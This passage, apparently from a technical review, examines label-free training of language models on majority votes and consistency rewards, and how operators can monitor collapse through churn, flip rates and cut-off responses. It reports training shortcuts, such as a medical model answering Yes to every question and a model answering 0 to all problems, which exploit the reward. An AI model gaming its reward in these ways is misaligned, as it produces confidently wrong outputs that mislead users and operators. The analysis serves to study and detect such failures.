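The results on MATH-500 fit this. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on majority votes, this time with free-form answers. A bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 samples is correct. It also lowered pass@1 compared with training without the bonus. The bonus may be worthwhile if a person or program can pick out the correct answer among the samples, but a user who sees only one answer is worse off.

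### Buying labels for selected questions

When a wrong answer leads the vote, a true label can reverse that lead, and labelling a few well-chosen questions may be affordable. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested how much of the damage comes from wrong majorities. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using majority votes as pseudo-labels. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels declined steadily before the models' performance dropped sharply. When they used the true labels to remove every question with a wrong pseudo-label, training remained stable.

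They then asked which questions most deserve a label. Their measure compares the scores that the sampled responses would receive with the true label (A) and with the pseudo-label (Ã):

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2,$$

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Each score is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. For three samples this gives:

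| Samples | Scores with the true label | Scores with the pseudo-label | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two share a wrong answer, one correct | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 | 3.46 |
| Two share a wrong answer, one has another wrong answer | 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 | 1.73 |
| Three share a wrong answer | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the first case, a label reverses the update. In the second, it only cancels a harmful update, because there is no correct response to reward. In the third, it has no effect on training, so a label no longer helps once a wrong answer has locked in. A method called TTRL-Guard tracks flip rates to try to catch questions before that point.

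Labelling the questions with the highest values of s improved performance more than any other selection rule Wang and colleagues compared. With the other rules, including random choice, training still collapsed. But calculating s requires the true label, so nobody can use s directly to choose which questions to label.

Their practical method, CARE, estimates it with two small classifiers. These use the model's internal states, the lengths of its responses and how its answers are distributed. In each round:

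1. The first classifier estimates how likely each pseudo-label is to be correct. Questions with the most reliable pseudo-labels keep them, with less weight where the classifier is less sure.
2. For the remaining questions, the second classifier estimates how many responses outside the majority are correct, and from this the value of s.
3. The operator buys labels for the questions with the highest estimates and leaves the rest out of that update.
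4. The new labels train both classifiers for the next round.

With labels for 20% of the questions, CARE outperformed training on majority votes alone in mathematics and logic, and its results were much closer to those of training with all the labels. That 20% is far more than the 1% that Shafayat and colleagues set aside to decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues also define success by a run's best checkpoint, which an operator would need more labels to find.

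Hwang and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to choose which questions to label, since the forecasts show before training which outcomes are still uncertain. This would direct labels to questions on which two answers are close, but it would miss a wrong answer that starts at 90%, because that outcome is already settled.

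## Training on rewordings and logical relations

A majority-vote reward compares answers to a single wording of a question. Comparing answers across several wordings should make the reward harder to exploit, and still requires no labels. In experiments so far, the extra wordings have helped a little, but preventing collapse has usually required something the model can't change during training, or can change only slowly.

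### Co-rewarding

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, used one wording of a problem to supply the pseudo-label for another:

1. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each mathematics problem with different words and a different setting, under instructions to keep the answer the same.
2. The model in training samples eight answers to the original and eight to the rewrite.
3. The most common answer to the rewrite becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and the most common answer to the original becomes the pseudo-label for the rewrite.
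4. Training rewards each answer that matches the pseudo-label from the other wording.

Suppose five of the eight answers to the original problem are 12 and three are 15, while the rewrite gets three 12s and five 15s. Ordinary voting would reinforce 12 on the original and 15 on the rewrite. Swapping the pseudo-labels rewards the minority answer for each wording, so neither lead grows. But swapping changes nothing when the same answer leads on both wordings, so a model that answers 0 to every problem still gets the full reward.

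A second version reduces the reward for that shortcut. It uses only the original wording and takes the pseudo-label from a vote over the answers of a teacher, which is a slowly changing average of the model's past versions. Early in training, each step mixes about 1% of the current model into the teacher, and this share falls towards 0.01%, so the starting model still makes up about a fifth of the teacher after 300 steps. If the current model starts answering 0 to everything, it loses reward because the teacher still gives other answers. A third version combines the teacher with the swapped pseudo-labels.

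Zhang and colleagues compared these versions with majority voting and two confidence rewards, self-certainty and entropy. All three of these baselines collapsed on both training sets, MATH (7,500 problems) and DAPO-14k (about 14,100). The swapped version stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, perhaps because MATH problems lend themselves to more varied rewording. The teacher version was stable on both. These are the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on two tests, in per cent:

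| Reward | MATH-500, trained on MATH | GSM8K, trained on MATH | MATH-500, trained on DAPO-14k | GSM8K, trained on DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 71.2 | 26.2 |
| True labels | 78.6 | 89.8 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| Self-certainty | 71.6 | 71.8 | 68.4 | 44.8 |
| Entropy | 77.0 | 88.1 | 76.6 | 82.8 |
| Majority vote | 77.4 | 90.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 |
| Swapped pseudo-labels | 78.8 | 91.3 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
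| Slow teacher | 78.0 | 88.9 | 77.8 | 91.9 |
| Both | 78.6 | 90.8 | 79.2 | 90.5 |

On MATH, the new methods barely differ from majority voting. On DAPO-14k, the versions with a teacher do much better than majority voting, but still score 4 to 6 points lower on MATH-500 than training with true labels. The pseudo-labels from majority voting eventually became almost entirely wrong, so its scores here probably come from a checkpoint before that happened.

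The swapped version also trains on twice as many problems, which might explain its gains. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary voting on both wordings without swapping the pseudo-labels. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the scores after training on MATH were:

| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the originals only | 58.6 | 38.8 |
| Votes on both wordings, not swapped | 59.8 | 40.0 |
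| Votes on both wordings, swapped | 60.3 | 40.9 |

The extra problems added about 1.2 points for each model, and swapping added another 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that swapping is key to preventing collapse. These scores are weak evidence for that, because the gaps are small and the experiment used the training set on which the swapped version was stable anyway.

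They also froze the teacher, and its pseudo-labels stayed about as accurate as they were at the start. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88.4% on GSM8K after training on DAPO-14k with the frozen teacher, compared with 94.0% when they slowly updated the teacher to follow the model.

### A model that answered Yes to every question

The clearest failure comes from medicine. MedGemma-4B is a Google model that answers questions about medical images. It sometimes gives different answers to "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" for the same chest X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, first tried to fix this by training only for agreement. If p and p′ are the model's Yes-or-No probabilities under the two wordings, training minimised

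$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') + D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p)\right],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, the loss is 0.27. If it gives 0.99 both times, the loss is 0, even when the lung is healthy. Within one pass through the training data, the model was answering Yes to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy had fallen to chance.

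Sadanandan and Behzadan prevented this by adding a term that uses the correct answer y:

$$L = L_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda\left[-\ln p(y) - \ln p'(y)\right].$$

They set λ to 1. When the correct answer is No, giving Yes a probability of 0.99 under both wordings now results in a loss of 9.2. In preliminary runs, a larger λ reduced the gain in consistency, while a smaller λ risked a partial collapse. The new term needs labels, and they used 500 labelled pairs of questions.

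On 158 test questions, the number with contradictory answers fell from 23 to 7. Wrong answers rose from 25 to 28, a difference well within chance. On 250 questions from another hospital data set, the violation rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

Replacing the labels with logical relations would remove some shortcuts, but the reward still wouldn't depend on what the X-ray shows. Negation would rule out answering Yes to everything, but a model could still answer Yes to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and No to "Is the image free of pneumothorax?" for every patient. Adding the rule that a normal scan shows no disease would catch this model when it reports a pneumothorax in a scan it also calls normal. But a model that calls every scan normal would satisfy all three relations and miss every disease.

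### When agreement and accuracy rose together

Consistency training has also had better results. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applied it to systems that search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model to answer from. Rewording a question changes which documents the search finds, as well as how the model reads the question. The researchers' method, Con-RAG, rewards each answer for resembling the answers to other wordings:

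$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \ne i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um}).$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the j-th answer to wording i, n is the number of wordings, g is the number of answers per wording, and sim measures overlap in words and short phrases. With six wordings and four answers to each, the full formula requires 20 comparisons per answer. To save computation, the researchers used only three of these comparisons per answer, chosen at random.

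The table shows the results of training on this reward alone. On TriviaQA, an answer counts as accurate if it exactly matches the label. On the two datasets with long answers, another language model judged accuracy. Consistency is the share of answer pairs that a language model judged to agree.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.0% → 51.5% | 73.0% → 79.0% |
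| ELI5 (requests for simple explanations) | Qwen2.5-3B | 38% → 58% | 35.3% → 42.8% |
| ELI5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 78% | 62.8% → 72.7% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 61% → 59% | 53.2% → 59.3% |

Consistency rose in all four cases and accuracy rose in three, but the accuracy gains are less certain. On TriviaQA, the share of responses that contained the correct answer rose only from 58% to 59%, so most of the gain in exact matches probably came from more concise answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 increased Qwen's ELI5 score from 38% to 52% without any training. The untrained models' accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions. With so few questions, changes of 2 or 4 points could easily be due to chance.

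The TriviaQA experiment also used labels indirectly. The language model that wrote the rewordings was given the correct answer, because rewordings written without it often changed the question. On HotpotQA, another set of short-answer questions, accuracy was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on rewordings written with access to the answer and 27.4% on those written without it. The rewordings of the long-answer questions used no labels.

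The researchers offer two explanations for the gains. Training on many wordings may teach the model to respond to the meaning of a question. Correct answers may also recur across wordings and documents more often than invented ones, so rewarding agreement favours the correct ones. The second explanation also supports majority voting, and it fails on questions where the model repeats a mistake.

They acknowledge that their method can make some outputs consistently wrong, and argue that this is still better than being both wrong and inconsistent. But being consistently wrong is worse for a user who might otherwise notice the contradiction. They make a similar point when they warn that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative.

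In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had people check whether the consistent answers were correct. Chain of Guidance produces training data. GPT-4 writes four paraphrases of a question, answers each one and shortens the answers. It then chooses an answer for each paraphrase from a list that also includes the known correct answer. A smaller model trains on the results.

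People then labelled the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat to held-out TruthfulQA questions:

| Training | Correct answers | Pairs with both answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 32.6% |
| Ordinary training on question-answer data | 52.3% | 32.5% |
| Chain of Guidance | 53.1% | 34.7% |

Both figures rose slightly. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that a correct answer stays correct under another wording, which was 65% both before training and after Chain of Guidance. The increase in correct pairs is therefore no larger than would be expected from the increase in accuracy alone. The held-out set had only about 80 questions, so even the accuracy gain may be due to chance. Automatic measures of agreement improved, with one rising from 0.218 to 0.265. Among standard benchmarks for other abilities, only GSM8K scores dropped significantly after the consistency training.

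### What held each model in place

| Training | What limited the model's drift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, agreement only | nothing | Yes to every question |
| MedGemma, combined loss | labels | fewer contradictions, similar accuracy |
| Co-rewarding, swapped pseudo-labels | penalty for moving away from the starting model | stable on MATH, collapsed on DAPO-14k |
| Co-rewarding, slow teacher | teacher and a smaller penalty | stable on both |
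| Con-RAG, long answers | retrieved documents and a penalty | more consistent, accuracy between 2 points lower and 20 higher |
| Chain of Guidance | GPT-4's answers and known correct answers | more consistent, slightly more accurate |

These anchors differ in how easily training can move them. Labels and documents don't change when the model does, and neither did the data from GPT-4. A slow teacher changes with the model after a delay. A penalty discourages drift, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. The swapped version of Co-rewarding collapsed on DAPO-14k even with a penalty five times as heavy as the teacher version's. The swapped version's pseudo-labels came from the current model, so a new tendency in the model could affect its answers to both wordings at once.

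Only the two versions of Co-rewarding were compared on the same models and problems. The other studies differ in too many ways for us to rank their anchors. Con-RAG's documents, for example, may matter less than its penalty. Con-RAG's researchers advise anyone without labels to choose the penalty's size using accuracy scores that a language model assigns on held-out questions, because the consistency reward is always highest with no penalty.

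### Keeping some relations for testing

A relation loses much of its value as a test once a model has trained on it, although any contradiction that remains still proves an error. Before training, a low rate of contradictions between paraphrases is some evidence that a model knows the answers. After training for agreement, the rate will be low both for a model that has learned more and for one that answers Yes to everything. In the X-ray experiment, contradictions fell by more than two thirds while the number of wrong answers stayed about the same, so an operator who used the violation rate to estimate errors would have thought the model had greatly improved.

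Testing on new questions doesn't solve this problem, because a shortcut such as answering Yes to everything works on those questions too. Higher consistency on new questions, which Con-RAG models showed when trained on one set of long-answer questions and tested on the other, therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut. The operator needs to test a different relation, preferably one that the likely shortcuts would violate.

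In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two responses to a request is better. Each pseudo-label combines the model's current vote with the average of its earlier pseudo-labels for the same pair, so a sudden change in the vote may not change the label. The earlier pseudo-labels mattered more than any other part of the method, and removing them lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks from 73.5% to 70.4%.

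A judge that always preferred the first response would earn the full reward for agreement. Swapping the order of the responses would reveal this bias, but the reward didn't use such swaps. Training with this reward still raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, from 78.6% to 80.3% in the standard test. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose more, from 69.7% to 74.2%, so the model probably became less sensitive to order as well as more accurate. Training with true labels raised these scores only to 80.0% and 71.4%.

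Liang and colleagues did use labels, both to remove training pairs that the model already judged correctly every time and to score the swap test. An operator without labels could still count how often swapping the responses changes which one the model prefers.

A rise in violations of a reserved relation shows that training has made the model's answers less consistent in a way that the reward doesn't measure. Correcting forecasts for negation had a similar side effect in ArbitrageForecaster. The operator learns less if violations fall or stay level, because the reserved relation may be too similar to the trained one. An operator who trains on paraphrases should therefore reserve negations or other difference relations. Even then, the model that calls every scan normal would pass.

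The reserved relation also becomes less useful as a test if the operator repeatedly uses it to choose between checkpoints or settings, because this selects models that happen to satisfy it. The operator can reserve another relation and test it only once, after making all those choices.

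## Tracking changed answers between checkpoints

An operator can also compare a model with its earlier versions by asking each checkpoint the same questions. The correct answers don't change during training, so this is an invariance relation. If a question has only one correct answer and two checkpoints answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong.

| Measure | What it counts | Needs labels? |
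|---|---|---|
| Churn | questions on which two versions give different answers | no |
| Flip rate | questions whose majority answer changes between consecutive training steps | no |
| Negative flips | questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly | yes |

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) calls negative flips "relevant churn" because churn also includes corrected mistakes and changes from one wrong answer to another.

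### Two bounds on accuracy

Let p be the share of questions that go from wrong to right, n the share that go from right to wrong, and w the share that go from one wrong answer to another. Churn is C = p + n + w. Accuracy rises by p and falls by n, so

$$|A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}| = |p - n| \le p + n \le C.$$

Accuracy therefore can't change by more than churn. The second bound is the earlier floor for pairs of answers, with churn as the violation rate. The average error rate of the two versions is at least C/2, so

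$$e_{\text{old}} + e_{\text{new}} \ge C.$$

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves this second bound and credits a similar result to Madani and colleagues (2004).

Suppose a person graded one checkpoint's answers and found 80% correct, and a later checkpoint changes 12% of the answers. The new accuracy is between 68% and 92%. The second bound doesn't narrow this range, because the old checkpoint's 20% error rate exceeds the churn. With 50% churn, however, the second bound would put the new error rate at 30% or more, so the new accuracy would be between 30% and 70%.

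If the operator kept the mark for each answer, the range of possible accuracy is much narrower. A correct answer that has changed is now wrong, so the operator can count these negative flips without grading anything new. If 9 of the 12 percentage points of churn are on answers that were correct, accuracy is now between 71% and 74%, depending on how many of the other changed answers are now correct.

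Churn is hard to infer from accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which may disagree on 1% to 19% of cases.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The negative flip rate comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other could therefore have changed up to 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong, and just as many from wrong to right.

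Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that training runs with the same starting values and order of data can still produce different models. For a small image classifier trained on graphics processors, small differences in the order of arithmetic operations led to 3.7% churn between runs, compared with zero on ordinary processors.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues found the same pattern in language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). They adapted Llama 1 and Llama 2 to HellaSwag, and the two models had nearly the same accuracy, 72.74% and 72.91%. But 10.27% of the questions were negative flips, and slightly more must have flipped from wrong to right, so at least a fifth of the answers changed. Their method trains the new model to imitate the old one wherever the new one predicts the wrong next word, and it cut negative flips by about 40%. They also count changes from one wrong answer to another as harmful,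 since users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. Adam and colleagues consider such changes benign.

### Answers that come and go during training

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for negative flips within a single training run. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with labels, saved eight checkpoints per run, and counted the questions that some checkpoint answered correctly but the last one got wrong. They call this temporal forgetting. It affected between 6.4% and 56.1% of a benchmark's questions. (Their abstract describes these figures as shares of the final errors, but their definition and results use all the questions.)

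The high end of this range is weak evidence of forgetting. The 56.1% comes from the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, on which the final checkpoint scored 25.3%, about the same as guessing. A model that guessed independently at all eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of the questions and right at the end on 25%, so it would appear to have forgotten 65%. Guessing can't explain the results on MATH-500, where answers are free-form and the figures ranged from 6.4% to 29.8%. But Li and colleagues took one answer per question at each checkpoint and didn't test how often the same checkpoint would give a different answer if asked again.

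Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several predictors of which answers an update will break, using six updates of open models and six benchmarks. Some predictors measured one model's confidence. Others compared the two versions, for example by how much more probability the new model assigns to its answer than the old model assigns to that same answer. No predictor was best in every case. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while comparisons between versions helped most often on harder mathematics and programming.

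Using labels to select questions also made the predictors look better than they would be in practice. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence predicted negative flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 when Sheng and Lu considered only questions that the old model had answered correctly. On all questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

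They then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems. They had picked the signal after seeing the results.

### Flip rate as a warning

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, propose the flip rate as an early warning during training on majority votes. In their runs, it typically rose early, while several answers competed for the majority, and fell as one became dominant. Accuracy dropped visibly only afterwards. For Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% after the rate collapsed.

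A low flip rate can therefore mean that the model has settled on either the right answer or a wrong one. In the earlier example of lock-in with three votes per step, the leading answer starts at 60% and reaches 96% after 60 steps. The flip rate, which is the chance that two consecutive votes disagree, falls from 46% to about 1% whether or not the leading answer is correct. Over the same period, accuracy on the question rises from 60% to 96% if the leading answer is correct and falls from 40% to 4% if it is wrong.

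Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, tries to act while answers are still competing. It changes the training in three ways, none of which uses labels:

1. It reduces the reward on questions whose majority answer keeps changing. If the answer changed in two of the last five steps, the reward falls by 20%, or by 44% if more than 60% of the samples currently agree.
2. While a question's flip rate is high, it gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the samples.
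3. Once a contested question has settled, it skips most further updates on that question.

The third change applies to questions that have settled on the right answer as well, because the method can't tell the two cases apart.

### Checking the count of degraded questions

Lin and colleagues report that ordinary majority-vote training led to more degraded questions than learned ones on MATH-500. For Llama 3.2 3B, they classify 53.8% as degraded and 0.2% as learned. The figures were 13.8% and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B.

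A question counts as degraded if at least 50% of its samples were correct at the start and that share later fell by more than 20 percentage points. A fall from 100% to 75% therefore qualifies, even though the majority answer is still right. A question counts as learned only if the share started below 15% and ended at 50% or more, so a rise from 20% to 100% doesn't qualify.

The Llama figures also conflict with the accuracy reported for the same training. Pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but the share of correct samples fell by an average of 63 points on the degraded questions, which alone would lower the overall average by 34 points. Including the other categories brings the drop to 36 points. Even if every category started as high as its definition allows, only about 31% of the samples could have been correct at the end.

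Lin and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides the damage because training improved questions the model could already solve. This explanation can't reconcile these numbers, since only 2.8% of the questions are in their category for stable correct answers. The two measurements must differ in some other way, perhaps in how they sample or grade the answers. Until someone explains the difference, the 53.8% is not a reliable estimate of how many questions the training damaged.

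The accuracy gains from TTRL-Guard don't depend on these categories. Average pass@1 on four mathematics tests was:

| Model | Untrained | Majority votes | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B had the largest relative gain, 54%, rising from 15.6% to 24.1% on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Lin and colleagues also report that TTRL-Guard cut the share of questions with falling accuracy on Llama's MATH-500 run from 60.2% to 28.0%, but that comparison relies on the doubtful measurements. They expect the method to work best when initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%, and its settings may need adjusting for each set of questions.

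### A model that changed without training

Some changed answers have nothing to do with training. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained Qwen3-8B the same 200 MATH-500 problems twice at temperature 0. On the second run, the model missed 9 problems it had solved on the first and solved 6 it had missed. In a comparison of two checkpoints, these changes would look like a net loss of three problems caused by training.

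The main cause was batching. A server that handles many requests together performs the arithmetic in a slightly different order, which can change a word and then everything that follows it. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 64 requests at a time and with one at a time:

| Changes in 200 problems | 64 requests at a time | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, or wrong to right | 16 | 4 |
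| Any change of answer | 25 | 5 |

The second row shows churn, at 12.5% and 2.5%. The 12% churn in the worked example could therefore occur without any training between the checkpoints. The bounds would still hold for the answers the operator compared, but the churn would not be evidence that training had changed the model.

Xu and colleagues control for noise by running a frozen, untrained copy of the model through the same evaluation as the trained one. Any gains and losses the frozen copy shows are noise. It needs as many checkpoints as the training run, because each comparison gives an answer another chance to change.

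They also replace single answers with 128 samples per problem. A problem becomes solved when at least 59% of its samples are correct and unsolved when fewer than 41% are. Between those limits it keeps its previous status. The limits lie two standard errors on either side of 50%:

$$0.5 \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{128}} = 0.5 \pm 0.09.$$

With this rule, the untrained model showed one loss and no gains, instead of nine losses and six gains. One of the nine apparent losses was a problem that the model solved in about 90% of samples both times.

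The last safeguard is a separate statistical test for each question. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses a test from clinical psychology that divides the change in a question's score by the standard error of the difference and counts the change as reliable if the result exceeds 1.96. An unchanged model would still exceed that threshold on about 5% of questions. Xu and colleagues use an exact test and correct for the number of questions. They pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 samples per problem, and tested whether the trained model solved each problem more often. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as the trained model, they found no improvements.

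Estimating the noise itself takes several measurements. One statistic counted problems that a model had never solved in 128 samples and later solved at least twice. The rate was zero in a first comparison of the untrained model with itself, but averaged 5.8% over all 110 comparisons between the eleven evaluations. Estimates from only four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and nine evaluations were needed for estimates to fall consistently within two percentage points of the 5.8% average.

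### Losses that remained

Some losses were much too large to be noise. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions, keeping either those that reached the correct answer or those that agreed with a majority vote. They tested it on 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time:

| Training | Gained | Lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with correct answers | 149 | 106 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
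| Solutions matching the majority | 145 | 88 | 55.0% → 59.0% |
| None (frozen control) | 10 | 8 | |

More than half of the losses in each trained model were larger than any change in the control's solve rates. Average accuracy still rose because the gains were larger. These problems were chosen because a model could easily get them right or wrong, so the 88 to 106 losses don't indicate how much a model forgets in general. On the 200 ordinary MATH-500 problems, the majority-vote model lost two and the control lost one.

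In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used majority votes as a reward and ran the training three times on the same problems. All three runs ended with the model repeating itself until it reached the length limit, after one, two or three updates. In one of them, the votes looked better just before the model failed:

| | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answers that were correct | 77.9% | 85.1% |
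| Average majority share | 78% | 86% |
| Test responses cut off after the update | 47% | 96% |
| Test accuracy after the update | 29.5% | 9.0% |

Before training, 4.5% of the test responses were cut off at the limit. This share can be measured without labels, and it would have given a clear warning after the first update, when test accuracy was still higher than the untrained model's 18.3%. In a second run, the majority share fell as the model failed, so neither a rise nor a fall in agreement reliably shows when to stop.

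Cut-off responses can also cause false alarms. When the researchers trained the model on a stronger model's solutions, its responses became wordier, and the share that reached the length limit on the 1,163 problems rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. Many of the model's apparent losses may have been unfinished answers.

### A monitoring procedure

These results suggest the following routine for an operator who trains a model on its own answers:

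1. Set aside several hundred unlabelled questions that the training won't use. Fix the prompt, the temperature, the length limit and the number of requests sent at once.
2. Before training, put these questions to the model several times, with many samples per question. Compare the repeats with each other to find the normal level of every measure below. Nine repeats would match what Xu and colleagues needed on 60 problems.
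3. At each checkpoint, compare the majority answers with those of the previous checkpoint and of the untrained model. Small changes add up. If 1% of the answers change at each of 20 checkpoints, up to 20% may differ from the start.
4. Test for each question whether the original majority answer has become rarer. With 128 samples per checkpoint, a fall from 60% to 50% could easily be chance. A fall from 60% to 40% would happen only about twice in 1,000 unchanged questions, so the test still needs a correction when there are many questions.
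5. Record the share of cut-off responses, the number of distinct answers across all the questions, and the violation rate of a reserved relation.

The measures are more informative in combination:

| Observation | Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Churn since the start is no higher than in the repeats | little has changed, including any initial errors | continue |
| Churn since the start is high and the flip rate has fallen | the model has settled on new answers, right or wrong | grade some of the changed answers |
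| More responses reach the length limit | repetition or a wordier style | pause, read some responses and retest with a higher limit |
| Unrelated questions get the same answer | collapse | return to an earlier checkpoint |

If the operator can afford any labels, the changed answers are the best place to spend them. Unchanged answers can't affect the change in accuracy, although they matter for estimating the error rate itself. In the example with 80% accuracy and 12% churn, suppose there are 1,000 questions and the operator grades both versions' answers to a random 60 of the 120 that changed. If 15 went from wrong to right, 27 went from right to wrong and 18 were wrong both times, the estimated change is

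$$\frac{15 - 27}{60} \times 12\% = -2.4 \text{ percentage points},$$

with a margin of about 1.8 points either way. Grading the new version on 60 questions drawn from all 1,000 would leave a margin of about ten points. On problems that nobody can grade, the operator would know only that accuracy had risen or fallen by at most 12 points.
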